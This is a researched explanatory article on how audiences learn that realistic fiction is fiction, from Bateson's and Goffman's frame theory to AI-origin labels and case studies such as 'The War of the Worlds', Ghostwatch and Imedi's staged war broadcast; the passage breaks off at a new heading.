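# How audiences are told that realistic fiction is fiction, from broadcast hoaxes to AI-generated video

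## What tells an audience that a work is fiction?

Realistic fiction here means fiction in the form of a record, such as an invented news bulletin, documentary, emergency call or home video. Radio drama took this form in the 1920s, and some listeners have mistaken it for fact ever since, most famously during the American radio play "The War of the Worlds" in 1938. Mock documentaries, satirical news and games that run through ordinary phones and websites have caused the same confusion, often despite carrying a notice that they were fiction. Generative AI now makes it cheap to produce convincing footage of things that never happened. In response, policymakers and technology companies have pushed to label AI-generated media, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Those labels are about how the media was made, whereas the older notices were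 about whether the events happened. A good deal of confusion comes from treating these as the same question.

### A dam that did not fail

Suppose a television channel shows a ten-minute fictional news bulletin about a dam failing in an invented valley. Actors play everyone on screen. A presenter reads out reports of flooding downstream, a correspondent shouts over a helicopter, and a shaky phone clip shows water crossing a road.

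Viewers can learn that a programme is fiction in many ways. The title might sound like a drama, the channel might show only drama, or the schedule might list the programme as a play. An announcer might tell viewers beforehand, or a caption might appear on screen. Some viewers will recognise the presenter as an actor from a police series. Others will grow suspicious when something implausible happens, such as a flood sweeping away a minister during an interview. The closing credits name a writer and a cast.

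Each of these is a frame marker, meaning any signal from which an audience can tell how to take a work, for example as fiction rather than as a report. Only the announcement and the caption are fiction labels, meaning notices that the events shown did not happen. The audience has to interpret the other markers, and can misinterpret them. In *Framing Errors*, an essay on audio drama, McMurtry retells a case involving *The Archers*, the BBC's long-running radio serial about a farming community. In the 1950s a woman overheard one of the actors talking and recognised his character's voice. She said her family had told her the man was fictional, but she had known he must be real. She took the voice as proof that the character existed, when it should have told her that she was hearing the actor who played him.

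Makers can also remove the signs that a work is fiction. Shortly before *The Archers* began, its creator, Godfrey Baseley, a well-known agricultural reporter, interviewed the cast in character as though he had driven out to a real farm. A Polish rural serial that began in 1960 did not name its actors at the end of each episode, which added to the realism. By contrast, audiences for *Cloverfield*, a 2008 monster film made entirely of supposed found footage, had learned beforehand from trailers in mainstream cinemas that it was fiction. McMurtry thinks that listings, trailers and similar material make such illusions easier to expose in film and television than on radio. If so, viewers lose that protection when a video circulates without this material.

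### "This is play"

A brief caption can change the meaning of ten minutes of television. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson explored the more general question of how one message can change the meaning of others. In January 1952 he went to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to look for evidence that animals can recognise a signal as a signal, something that another animal may fake or not mean. In *A Theory of Play and Fantasy* (1955), he reports seeing two young monkeys there playing at fighting. Their moves resembled those of combat without being quite the same, and it was plain to him that neither monkey took them for combat. Bateson reasoned that the monkeys must also be exchanging a message about how to take their nips, which in words would be "this is play". He called messages of this kind metacommunicative, meaning that they communicate about communication.

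A bite can stand for an attack. A playful nip stands for a bite but not for the attack, and the bite it stands for never took place. The dam bulletin works the same way. When the actor at the desk reads out that the dam has failed, the actor imitates a news report without vouching for the event, and no dam has failed.

Bateson calls the context that such a message sets up a frame. He compares it to a picture frame, which lets viewers know that they should think about the picture differently from the wallpaper around it. Any message that defines a frame "gives the receiver instructions or aids" for understanding what is inside it. Most of these messages are implicit.

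Signals that something is play can also fail. Bateson cites a peace-making ceremony from the Andaman Islands in which each side is ceremonially free to strike the other. Participants are always liable to mistake the ritual blows for real ones, and the ceremony then becomes a battle. He writes that even someone at play "must often be reminded" that it is play, which is roughly the argument for a caption that stays on screen. He also describes games that players build around the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of new members. Some alternate reality games, which run through ordinary websites, calls, messages and places and are often presented as real, are similar.

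Bateson drew the play frame as a box with the sentence "All statements within this frame are untrue" written inside it. The sentence applies to itself, which makes it the liar paradox. A broadcaster faces a practical version of this puzzle if the presenter of the dam bulletin turns to the camera and says that none of this is real, because viewers must work out whether the actor or the character is speaking. An announcer who speaks for the channel before the bulletin starts avoids this ambiguity.

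The essay also describes a man at a 3D film who feels real terror when a spear flies out of the screen, although there is no spear in the cinema. A film can badly frighten people who would correctly call it a film if asked. When an account describes a panicking audience, the fright alone is therefore weak evidence that the audience took a fiction for news.

Bateson proposed all this as a hypothesis, based on a visit to a zoo, some anthropology and a lot of logical argument. He did not say how often frames fail or for whom.

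### Keying, fabrication and plain mistakes

The sociologist Erving Goffman took up the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974) and also asked which participants know what is really going on. Some activity is just what it appears to be, such as a newsreader reading the news. People can transform such activity in two ways. In a keying, a term Goffman borrowed from music, they turn it into something modelled on the original but "seen by the participants to be something quite else", in the definition that Davis (1975) quotes in *Review Symposium*. Plays, novels, cartoons and radio dramas are keyings. In a fabrication, one or more people manage what happens so that others will form "a false belief about what it is that is actually going on". Fabrications can be benign, like practical jokes and some psychology experiments, or exploitative, like con games.

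Brooks, in *Understanding Virtuality*, quotes Goffman's remark that a keying may change an activity only slightly while it "utterly changes" what the participants would say was going on. Realistic fiction is an extreme case. An opera is recognizable as a performance throughout, but a fictional news bulletin copies the desk, graphics and tone of real news as closely as its budget allows, so audiences must rely almost entirely on the markers around it to tell that it is fiction.

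Goffman's distinction also helps to define two terms that people tend to use loosely, "mockumentary" and "broadcast hoax". A mockumentary is a fiction in the form of a documentary, whether or not its makers mean to deceive anyone. A broadcast hoax is a broadcast whose makers intend at least part of the audience to believe an invented event for a time. A programme can meet both definitions. A mockumentary that everyone watches as fiction is a keying, but a hoax is a fabrication even if the presenter reveals the joke at the end.

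The same programme can be a keying for some viewers and a fabrication for the rest. Imagine that the makers of the dam bulletin mention that it is a play only in the printed listings, in the hope that casual viewers will fall for it. Those who read the listings sit down to a drama. Those who did not are the targets of a deception, and they are watching the same pictures. The Italian station RAI Radio 2 produced something like this split in 2008 and 2009 with *Amnèsia*, in which a young man told listeners, over 235 episodes, that he had woken up one morning without his memories of the past year. The station played it as fact, in a slot that it normally gave to fiction. McMurtry, who draws on research by Tiziano Bonini, reports that many listeners thought at once that the story had to be true. Many of those who wrote to the makers, on the other hand, felt that they knew it was fiction and did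 not mind. (People who write to a programme are hardly a sample of its audience, so the size of each group is anyone's guess.)

People can also mistake fiction for reality when nobody meant to fool them. Davis gives the example of someone who sees a crew filming a bank robbery and thinks the robbery is real. A late joiner, someone who starts watching or listening after the opening notice, is often in the same position. McMurtry calls such mistakes framing errors and repeats an extreme example from the 1920s, in which an American policeman heard screams from a radio through an open window and burst into the house to stop what he thought was an assault. No announcement could have helped him, because he was not part of the programme's audience.

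A framing error and a successful hoax feel the same at the moment of belief, but differ in what happens afterwards. According to Davis, fabricated frames break down more easily than keyed ones because they depend on some people knowing less than others, and they do more damage to the reputation of whoever maintained them.

### Six conditions for a marker

For a marker to work on a particular viewer, several things must go right in turn. The list below was made for this reference to sort cases and does not come from Bateson or Goffman. Here, "opening notice" means an announcement or caption that appears once, before or at the start of a work, and "excerpt" means a part of a work that someone copies and passes on without the rest.

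1. The marker must reach the viewer. Someone who switches on in the third minute of the dam bulletin never gets the opening notice.
2. The viewer must notice it. The caption was on screen, but everybody was looking at the water.
3. The viewer must understand it. "A dramatisation" leaves some people thinking that a real dam failed and that actors are re-enacting it.
4. It must outweigh contrary signals. The caption reads "fiction", while a newsreader whom the viewer has trusted for years gives out an emergency number.
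5. It must survive copying. Somebody posts forty seconds of the flood as an excerpt, and the notice stays behind.
6. The viewer must remember it. A month later they recall that a dam failed somewhere and have forgotten that it was in a play.

Different markers have different weaknesses. Credits are hard to misread, but they come too late for a viewer who has already acted on the story, for example by phoning a relative. A running caption, which stays on screen or returns during the work, reaches viewers who join late, but anyone who copies the clip may crop it out. Using several markers together can make up for the weaknesses of each. Whether a marker works also depends on the individual viewer, so the presence of a disclaimer is little evidence of how a programme's audience understood it.

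### Fiction labels and origin labels

The dam bulletin might also carry the words "AI generated". This is an origin label, which indicates only how a work was made. Works made with or without AI can show real or invented events, so there are four combinations.

| | The events are real | The events are invented |
|---|---|---|
| **Made with AI** | An AI-generated animation of an actual dam failure, based on survey measurements | The dam bulletin with a generated presenter and generated water |
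| **Made without AI** | A news crew's footage of a dam giving way | The dam bulletin with actors in a studio |

An origin label fits the top row and a fiction label fits the right-hand column, so both are correct only for the bulletin with the generated presenter. A rule requiring AI labels would leave the studio version unlabelled, as it would every radio play of the 1930s. It would also require a label on the accurate animation, and some viewers will take that label for a warning.

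Real productions do not always fit in one row. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) describe an artist who generates an image and then paints over it by hand, and a bulletin with human actors and a generated flood would be just as hard to place. Their main objection to visible "AI-generated" labels concerns the columns. They argue that such a label doesn't show whether the content is true, since an AI-generated video may animate sound medical data and a person can fabricate a lie without AI. They also expect that once labels are common, people will start to assume that unmarked material is real. Their paper is an argument about disinformation and shared authorship. They report no experiment of their own and barely discuss drama, but the same reasoning applies to it.

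Wittenberg and colleagues divide labels differently. They compare process-based labels, which are origin labels, with labels that indicate a potential to mislead, which *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on credits for AI content in social media feeds, describes as harm-based. A harm-based label doesn't identify a work as fiction either. "This video may mislead" would make a viewer of the dam bulletin wary without telling them whether water was coming down the valley. If the makers of a drama had openly declared it as fiction, the same label would seem to accuse them of deceit. European rules combine origin and the potential to mislead. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the European Commission's election guidelines as recommending prominent marking for synthetic or manipulated media that "falsely appear authentic or truthful", a phrase also used in the EU's legal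 definition of a deep fake.

Experiments suggest that people read origin labels as judgements about truth. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which some respondents, chosen at random, saw a line at the foot of articles attributing the text to ChatGPT. They had less confidence in the accuracy of the information than other respondents did, although the line concerned only who or what had written the article. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises an experiment with pictures that found mistakes in both directions. Labels on AI-generated images made participants less ready to believe false claims that came with those images, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims beside labelled images, and readier to believe false claims beside human-made ones. The experiment tested claims rather than dramas, so the result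 may not carry over. If it does, each AI label that viewers saw elsewhere would make the actors' version of the dam bulletin more believable.

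## How many listeners believed the famous radio dramas?

At eight o'clock Eastern time on Sunday, 30 October 1938, an announcer on the American network CBS introduced Orson Welles and the Mercury Theatre on the Air in "The War of the Worlds". The company dramatised a literary work every week, and this one was H. G. Wells's 1898 novel about Martians invading England. The scriptwriter, Howard Koch, had six days to turn it into news bulletins. Koch (1970) recalls in *The Panic Broadcast* that he could use little of the book except the idea of an invasion and the look of the Martians and their machines. To choose a new landing site, he shut his eyes and put his pencil down on a road map of New Jersey. It hit Grovers Mill, near Princeton.

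The play began like an ordinary evening of radio, with a weather report and dance music from a hotel. Then a special bulletin reported strange explosions on Mars, and more bulletins followed. According to the 1938 New York Times report that Old Radio Times (2013) reprints, a "meteor" landed near Princeton, killed 1,500 people and turned out to be a metal cylinder full of creatures with death rays. When the Martians attacked, Welles cut off the actor playing the reporter at the scene and held the silence for several seconds. Such dead air was new to radio, according to The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015), a review of A. Brad Schwartz's book about the broadcast. In Koch's script, the CBS building was then destroyed, and the invasion ended with a lone amateur radio operator asking whether anyone else was on the air. The rest of the play was a survivor's diary,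 which sounded much less like news.

### Forty minutes without a notice

In a statement that night, reprinted in Click Americana's *When the Martian invasion of 'War of the Worlds' was broadcast*, CBS said it had made it clear four times during the programme that the story was fiction. The first notice came at 8:00, the second and third came before and after a short intermission at about 8:40, and the last came at the end of the hour, when Welles compared the play to "dressing up in a sheet and jumping out of a bush" (quoted in Potter, 2003, *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*).

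The first false bulletin went out within two minutes of the start, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. Anyone who tuned in at 8:03 therefore heard more than half an hour of invasion before CBS again said the programme was fiction. Newspapers had listed it as a play, but listeners had to check the listing. The pace of the story was another clue. Koch points out that the Martians leave their planet, land, defeat the army and occupy whole regions in forty-five minutes of real time.

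Two surveys provide evidence about who missed the opening notice. CBS commissioned one the day after the broadcast, and over the following week interviewers across the country questioned 920 people who had heard the play. The American Institute of Public Opinion, a polling organisation, ran the other about six weeks after the broadcast. The table gives results from both as reported in *Lessons from The 'Mars Invasion'* (1940), an article in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*. The table's last row is calculated from the rows above, and the CBS figure for hearing the start is the remainder.

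| | CBS survey | Institute poll |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned in late | 42% | 61% |
| Heard the start | about 58% | 35% |
| Heard the start and took the play for news | 12% | 4% |
| Share of those hearing the start who took it for news | about 21% | about 11% |

(The article also says that 54 people made up the 12%. Since 54 is 12% of about 450, the CBS percentages probably cover only half of the people interviewed.)

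In both surveys, listeners who tuned in late were much more likely than others to take the play for news. Missing the notice may not explain the whole difference. Potter writes that some people tuned in because neighbours or relatives had phoned to tell them about the Martians, so they already expected a real invasion. Saying they had tuned in late also gave listeners who felt foolish a good excuse. More people may have used it after weeks of newspaper stories about gullible listeners, which could partly explain why the institute's figure is so much higher than CBS's.

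Between one in nine and one in five of those who heard the start still believed the invasion was real (bottom row), so an opening notice does not reliably prevent belief. In the CBS survey, 33 of the 54 such listeners said that the interruption had seemed authentic. They had tuned in for a play and thought that a newsroom had broken into it, as newsrooms had done repeatedly during the European crisis that autumn. They could accept the opening notice and still believe in the Martians, because they thought the notice applied to the play and not to the bulletins. About a tenth of the 54 said that they had paid no attention to the announcements.

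### Two per cent, or six million

On the night of the broadcast, the ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and asked what programme they were listening to. About 2% named a play, "the Orson Welles program" or something else that indicated CBS, and nobody named a news broadcast. In Slate (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow rely heavily on these answers to argue that "almost nobody was fooled". Welles's play aired opposite one of the most popular programmes in the country, a variety show with the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen, and several important CBS stations, including the one in Boston, carried local programmes instead of the play.

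The Hooper figure is good evidence that the audience was small, but much weaker evidence about what the audience believed. Two per cent of 5,000 is 100 households, and even if 3% of all listening households would have answered "news", a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The question was also a poor test of belief, because Hooper's staff asked only what people were listening to. Someone who thought that a bulletin had interrupted the Mercury Theatre could still truthfully answer "the Orson Welles program". The Library of Congress (2016) nevertheless describes the same survey as showing that most listeners knew the play was fiction.

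Pooley and Socolow also quote Frank Stanton of CBS, who recalled much later that those who heard the play took it as a prank. But at least 12% of the listeners his own network surveyed had taken the play for news, not counting those who tuned in late.

The best-known estimate of the audience is far larger. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril put it at 6 million or more. Six million was nearly 5% of the US population of roughly 130 million, more than twice Hooper's share of households. Cantril relied heavily on the institute's poll, and he admitted that its audience figure was more than double any other known measure. He reasonably defended it on the ground that the institute had reached small communities and homes without telephones, which ratings companies tended to miss because, like Hooper, they surveyed by phone. But the poll came after six weeks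 of publicity, which Cantril conceded might have affected the answers. People who had only read about the broadcast may have come to remember hearing it.

Neither number can be adjusted to produce the other. Pooley and Socolow point out that nobody has ever worked out how many listeners switched over from Bergen's show when a song came on, so accounts that assume a great surge are no help. The CBS survey gives some idea of the late joiners' plans. Two-thirds had not known what they wanted to hear when they turned their dials, and 12% had meant to catch Welles from the beginning.

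### What "frightened" meant

Cantril estimated that 1.2 million listeners were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited". In *'War of the Worlds' radio panic was overstated*, the media historian W. Joseph Campbell (2010) objects that Cantril never made clear how these differed or estimated how many people acted on them. The 1.2 million would also include listeners who were frightened even though they knew the drama was fiction, like Bateson's man at the 3D film.

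A listener can mistake a radio drama for news, be frightened by it, or act on it without doing the other two. Some people believe the play but stay calm because the reported Martian landing is in another state, while others are too frightened to go upstairs even though they know it is fiction. Someone who phones the police may be frightened or just curious, or may not have heard the broadcast.

According to a psychology blog post about Cantril's study, *Invasion From Mars*, 1.7 million listeners took the play for news and "a further" 1.2 million were frightened. The two groups can hardly be separate, since anyone frightened because they believed in the invasion belongs in both. If the 1.7 million also came from the institute's poll, about 28% of listeners believed the play. Subtracting the 4% who believed it despite hearing the start leaves 24%, or about four in ten of the late joiners, compared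 with one in nine of those who heard the opening. These figures are rough and the poll has the faults already described, but it would take a large error to close the gap.

Cantril's interviews, which people often confuse with his estimates, help explain why some listeners believed the play but cannot show how common belief was. Starting a week after the broadcast, his team spent about three weeks interviewing 135 people, 100 of whom were chosen because they were known to have found the play upsetting. Schwartz accuses Cantril of having "deliberately oversampled" frightened people and of ignoring survey data from listeners who knew that they were hearing fiction. Oversampling is a reasonable way to find out why people believed something, and interviewees told the team about the familiar place names and the prestige of the speakers, who included invented professors, military officials and a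 secretary of the interior. But a reader who learns that 100 of 135 interviewees were upset may easily mistake that for the proportion of all listeners who were.

Later writers have also described frightened listeners as having acted on their fear. Potter, in an article for the magazine of the US National Archives, writes that at least a million of the nine to twelve million listeners were scared "into some sort of action", but Cantril's figure of about a million included people who were merely excited.

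### What people did

Telephoning is the best-documented response. Potter reports that the New York Times switchboard counted 875 calls, and that by one estimate New York's police headquarters received more than 2,000 within fifteen minutes. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained to the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, that the play had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. It is hard to estimate from these calls how many people believed the play. The New York Times noted at the time that some callers had only heard about the broadcast from others, and some people who rang the police may have been checking whether it was true. Potter also describes listeners who looked out of the window, tried another station or checked the printed schedule, and who presumably stopped believing soon afterwards.

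There is much less evidence of flight and injury. Koch's book reproduces a front-page report that more than twenty families in a single Newark block had rushed out of their homes, and Schwartz's book opens with a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape, so some people probably did flee. Checks have failed to support the more dramatic claims. Time's *RADIO 1938* (1938) reported that St. Michael's Hospital in Newark had treated 15 people for shock. Cantril's researchers investigated a rumour about the same hospital and found it inaccurate, and none of the six New York hospitals they asked had a record of any case caused by the broadcast. The Washington Post reported a fatal heart attack in Baltimore, which no one seems to have confirmed.

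Koch is a poor witness to the chaos, although his publisher wrote on the book's jacket that he "was there". He listened at home, went to bed and slept through the telephone call about the uproar. He says his description of cars racing through Newark is based on what people told him later. On his way to a barber the next morning, he overheard the words "invasion" and "panic" and concluded that Hitler had attacked another country.

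### Why the newspapers reported a panic

The revisionists agree that the press exaggerated the panic, and several offer a motive. Radio had taken advertising from newspapers during the Depression, and Pooley and Socolow argue that publishers used the play to persuade advertisers and regulators that the new medium was irresponsible. Campbell likewise writes in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011) that the broadcast gave newspapers an exceptional opportunity to censure a competitor.

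Schwartz agrees that there was no mass panic but doubts that newspapers exaggerated the fear to discredit radio. He notes that newspaper circulation rose along with radio's popularity, and that broadcast news may have increased demand for newspapers. This only partly answers the argument, because circulation is not the same as advertising revenue. An editorial in the New York World-Telegram of 1 November, which Koch reprints, is also hard to reconcile with a campaign against radio. The paper accepted that thousands had been scared and hoped that it would never happen again, but it opposed censorship and preferred a radio system free to make occasional blunders.

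Campbell explains the headlines without assuming any motive. The play ran from eight to nine on a Sunday evening, when newsrooms had few staff and morning papers were close to their deadlines. Editors depended on the Associated Press and other wire services, whose bureaus sent in short anecdotes from all over the country. An editor who received stories from thirty towns would naturally think the whole country was in uproar, even if only one family in each town had been frightened. Rivalry may well have shaped the indignant editorials of the following days, but the first headlines would probably have been much the same without it.

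### Barsebäck, 1973

A Swedish broadcast thirty-five years later gave researchers a better chance to separate belief from behaviour. On 13 November 1973, the youth department of Sveriges Radio, the national broadcaster, aired an invented news report about an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear power station, across the water from Copenhagen. Peter Bennesved describes the programme in a chapter of Norén and Stjernholm (2019), *Efterkrigstidens samhällskontakter*, a collection on public information in post-war Sweden. In the story, a pipe had burst in the cooling system, the emergency cooling had failed and the core had melted. The wind was carrying radioactive gas towards Denmark, where a correspondent reported that people were fleeing in panic to shelters. Actors played everyone, including a former prime minister who said the government had never called such an accident impossible.

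The programme's makers, partly inspired by Welles, wanted an attention-grabbing introduction to a recorded debate about nuclear power. They set the accident about a decade in the future. When the programme aired, the nuclear plant was an empty shell with no radioactive material on site, so a listener who knew it was unfinished could have dismissed the report at once. According to audience figures, more than a million people had their radios on.

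The next day's papers reported panic in Skåne, the province around Barsebäck. Some repeated a rumour that about fifty people had queued at a shelter in Lund. The government's board for psychological defence then commissioned a study from three sociologists at Lund University, Karl Erik Rosengren, Peter Arvidson and Dahn Sturesson. They surveyed 1,089 people by telephone and found no cases of people fleeing in panic.

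The design improves on the work of 1938. The researchers did not rely on people who had complained or on a group picked for having been upset, and they asked about behaviour as well as belief. If the sample was random, finding nobody who fled among 1,089 people is still compatible with up to about 0.3% of the surveyed population having fled. That rules out anything on the scale the headlines reported, but the survey could have missed a queue of fifty people in one town.

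For stories of that kind, the researchers traced the reporting instead. According to Bennesved, the tales of long queues at shelters in Lund and Copenhagen and of mass evacuation in Denmark came from the fictional broadcast itself. Radio and television spread them that evening, journalists passed them to one another, and newspapers then printed them as the public's reaction.

This does not mean that listeners in Skåne understood the programme. Bennesved quotes an interviewee who had felt as though war had broken out and everybody was going to die. She thought of going out to find her husband, but he came home safely on the tractor. She had completely misunderstood the broadcast and was terrified, but a neighbour watching the house would have seen nothing unusual.

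### Quito, 1949

The worst consequences of any version of "The War of the Worlds" came in Ecuador. On 12 February 1949, Radio Quito broadcast a Spanish-language adaptation in which the Martians reached the outskirts of the capital. After Radio Quito admitted the attack was fiction, an angry crowd besieged the building the station shared with the newspaper *El Comercio* and set it on fire, killing people trapped inside.

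The fire and the deaths are well established, since newspapers in Ecuador and abroad reported them within days. Published death tolls, however, range from about six to about twenty. Later accounts of who planned the hoax and who knew of it beforehand are also less certain, because they rely heavily on recollections. No survey of listeners comparable to the American or Swedish ones is known, so the number who believed in the Martians can only be guessed.

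The crowd attacked the station after learning that there were no Martians, so the deaths are evidence of rage at being deceived, and only indirectly of belief. This is an extreme case of the damage that Davis expected when a fabricated frame breaks down. A station that planned only for the risk of frightening its audience would have missed the greater danger of enraging it.

### Counting complaints

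The letters Americans wrote about the 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast can't substitute for a survey, because the share that were unfavourable ranged from 9% to about 60% depending on who received them. Of the 1,770 people who wrote to CBS's main station, 1,086 (about 61%) were complimentary. Of the 1,450 letters to the Mercury Theatre, 91% were positive. More than 600 people contacted the Federal Communications Commission, and only about 40% of them supported the broadcast. Admirers tended to write to the actors, while people who wanted somebody punished tended to write to the commission, which never penalised CBS or Welles.

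A complaint also doesn't establish that the person who made it was fooled. Some people complain on behalf of others, and many who are fooled never complain. Headlines are even weaker evidence, as the Swedish reporting showed. To measure misunderstanding, fear and action, researchers have to choose people regardless of whether they complained, then ask each of them what they thought the programme was, how they felt and what they did. They should ask soon after the broadcast, before news coverage influences what people remember.

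In a letter in the regulator's files, Clifford Sickles, aged twelve, of Rockford, Illinois, wrote that he had enjoyed the broadcast but had to turn it off after about half of it because his mother and sister got frightened. A count of letters would include him as a satisfied listener and miss the two frightened ones. If his estimate of half is roughly right, the family switched off some ten minutes before CBS next announced that it was a play.

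## When must the notice appear: before, during or after the programme?

Listeners who missed CBS's opening announcement in 1938 were the most likely to mistake "The War of the Worlds" for news. Since then, television companies have put notices before, during and after fictional programmes that imitated live news or a live special, and some have repeated the notices.

### A drama for Halloween

On 31 October 1992, BBC1 showed *Ghostwatch*, a ninety-minute drama presented as a live investigation of a haunted council house in north-west London. Michael Parkinson, a veteran presenter known for BBC journalism and light entertainment, hosted from a studio. Sarah Greene, familiar from children's television, reported from the house, and her husband Mike Smith took viewers' calls. None of it was live, and the crew had filmed the outdoor scenes that summer.

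The BBC did give notice beforehand. Its listings magazine, *Radio Times*, billed the programme as "A Screen One Special drama for Hallowe'en by Stephen Volk", according to the text reproduced in Electric Sheep Magazine's *Ghostwatch* (2012). But the rest of the billing presented it as factual. It asked whether this was really the most haunted house in Britain and promised that the BBC would turn its cameras on the ghosts, so anyone who skipped the first line would have expected a documentary.

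On air, viewers of *Ghostwatch* saw the Screen One logo and two brief title cards, the second of which ended with "by Stephen Volk". The credit suggested that the programme was scripted, since live broadcasts do not usually have a playwright. The announcer did not say plainly that it was fiction. Steward and Zborowski's *(G)hosting Television* describes the announcement as presenting the programme both as a Screen One film and as an outside broadcast, with the distinction between fact and fiction unclear. It also notes that *Ghostwatch* began at 9.25 pm, when programmes on the other channels were still running, so many viewers probably missed the title cards.

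Nothing later in the programme corrected them. A little over an hour in, Parkinson told anyone who had switched on for the next programme that the BBC was staying with events at the house. This was an ideal moment to remind viewers that they were watching a play, but Volk's script used it to make the emergency more convincing.

Barnett (2017) reports that the phone number shown on screen during *Ghostwatch* was a working BBC line, answered by members of the Society for Psychical Research who had instructions to tell callers at once that they were watching a drama. Far more people rang than the makers had planned for, and the lines jammed. The evening's clearest notice that the programme was fiction therefore reached only viewers who doubted what they saw, rang the number and got through.

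When the programme ended, an announcer moved on to the football without explaining anything. Volk, who says he never meant *Ghostwatch* as a hoax, told Barnett that the BBC should have "come clean at the end", perhaps with a short programme on how the drama was made. The following week, Greene went on the children's programme *Blue Peter* to show young viewers that she was unharmed, according to the New Statesman.

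In 1995 the Broadcasting Standards Council, which heard complaints about British television, ruled against the BBC over *Ghostwatch*. The Council had at first refused to consider a complaint from the parents of a teenager who died after watching the programme, but they won leave in the High Court to challenge that refusal, The Independent reported. Williams reports in *BBC criticised over 'Ghostwatch' drama* that the Council found the programme's scenes excessively frightening and distressing. It also criticised the BBC for failing to give adequate warning, although the BBC had trailed the programme as a drama, and accused it of deliberately trying "to cultivate a sense of menace". LADbible quotes the Council as telling the BBC that it had a duty to "do more than simply hint at the deception". The Council evidently accepted that the BBC had given hints, but objected that they left too much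 for viewers to work out.

### Thirty-five complaints or fifty thousand

Published figures for the number of people who complained about *Ghostwatch* run from 35 to 50,000, largely because they count different things.

The Council received 35 formal complaints, plus the one from the parents three months later. The BBC's duty office logged 835 calls, which the presenter Anne Robinson broke down on *Points of View*, the BBC's programme for viewers' letters. She reported that 382 callers said the show had insulted their intelligence, 275 found it in poor taste, 62 complained generally and 116 had thoroughly enjoyed it. Steward and Zborowski trace the figure of 20,000 to several later accounts. It refers to callers who were trying to get through at one point in the evening. Barnett gives an estimate of 20,000 to 50,000 complaints.

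At some point, attempted calls seem to have been mistaken for complaints. They are an especially poor substitute here because the presenters had asked viewers to ring in with their own ghost stories, so viewers who were enjoying themselves could have jammed the lines as easily as terrified ones. The duty office's categories don't show who believed the programme either. A caller who felt insulted might have believed in the ghost for an hour or seen through it in a minute. More than 11 million people watched, so even the 835 were about one viewer in 13,000.

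All these counts leave out how a viewer's belief can change during the programme. Barnett, who watched alone in a bed and breakfast, remembers being convinced for the first half, then realising that the show had a script. Near the end, when Smith seemed to panic about his wife, he began to wonder again whether it was real.

### Imedi's war

Georgia's Imedi TV opened with a much plainer notice on Saturday, 13 March 2010, but its broadcast still caused national alarm. Civil.ge's *Fake Report on Renewed War Triggers Panic, Anger on Imedi TV* (2010) gives an almost line-by-line account. Shortly before eight in the evening, Natia Koberidze, presenter of the weekly programme *Special Report*, told viewers they were about to see a "simulated" edition of *Kronika*, the channel's regular news. She said it would show how events might develop if Georgians did not unite against Russia's plans.

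*Kronika* then began at its usual time with its usual anchor, Lasha Kharazishvili. For thirty minutes he reported that Russian forces were heading for the capital, that aircraft had bombed its airport and that President Mikheil Saakashvili might be dead. Georgia and Russia had fought a war about a year and a half earlier.

None of the captions on the screen disclosed that Imedi had staged the report. They were part of the story. One announced the mobilisation of the occupying forces, and another labelled old footage of President Obama "live". Someone who tuned in at five past eight had little to show them it was fiction except oddities such as Kharazishvili's mention, in March, of unrest that had begun on 7 June. Mobile networks failed for several minutes, and news agencies reported a rise in calls to the ambulance service.

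Afterwards Koberidze explained to "those who have just joined us" that these were not the day's real events. She had to repeat this several times during the studio discussion because viewers kept phoning to complain. About an hour after the bulletin ended, the president's spokesperson came into the studio and told the audience that there should have been a caption. DFWatch, a Georgian news site, later reported that producers had considered running a continuous banner but that Saakashvili had told them not to, because it would spoil the effect. That claim depends on a phone recording that DFWatch says British forensic experts authenticated, but which is still disputed.

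A year later the Caucasus Research Resource Centers (CRRC), a research organisation, asked Georgians who had watched the broadcast when they found out it was staged. In CRRC's *When did you find out that the Russian military attack was staged?* (2011), 22% said they had read the information at the beginning, 13% that friends or relatives had told them during the show, and 62% that they realised only after it ended. This is much better evidence than a count of calls. CRRC's *Media survey in Georgia, 2011* (2011) describes face-to-face interviews with 2,009 adults across the country, excluding areas affected by military conflict, with a response rate of 78%.

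The 62% may still be too high. Respondents could choose between only three explanations, and none fitted a viewer who had worked out the truth halfway through, for example from the date. "After the end" also covers both people who heard Koberidze's explanation a minute later and people who learned the truth the next morning. Respondents were recalling the broadcast after a year of talk about it. In CRRC's *Viewed Imedi staged show or heard about it* (2011), 68% of those who knew of the show said they had watched it, and some of them may have been remembering clips.

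Even after a generous correction, a great many people would still not have known what they were watching. Imedi blamed this on people tuning in late, and maintained in an apology that Caucasian Knot (2010) quotes that those who watched "from the very beginning" had known it was a simulation. CRRC's figures cannot confirm this, because they do not separate viewers who heard Koberidze's introduction from those who missed it. Some people may well have heard her and misunderstood. The word "simulated" came in the middle of a speech about how dangerous Russia was becoming, and the next thing viewers saw was the eight o'clock news.

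In CRRC's *Main feeling while watching the show* (2011), 37% of viewers chose frightened as their main feeling, 13% chose confused and 11% chose panicked. These answers add little evidence about whether viewers believed the show, since people can be frightened by a drama.

Within a day, the Georgian National Communications Commission (2010) called the programme a gross violation of its code and concluded that an important part of the audience had been misled. As quoted by GYLA, an association of Georgian lawyers, the code told broadcasters to avoid staging reports in news programmes or to make the staging clear. On 15 March the commission ordered Imedi to announce the breach on its main news and apologise. Some critics thought this too soft because the law allowed a fine of 0.5% of annual income. Civil.ge's *Imedi TV Apologizes Again* reports that the anchor read out the apology on 20 March.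 It came 27 minutes into the bulletin, so anyone who watched only the headlines would have missed it too.

### "Bye Bye Belgium", minute by minute

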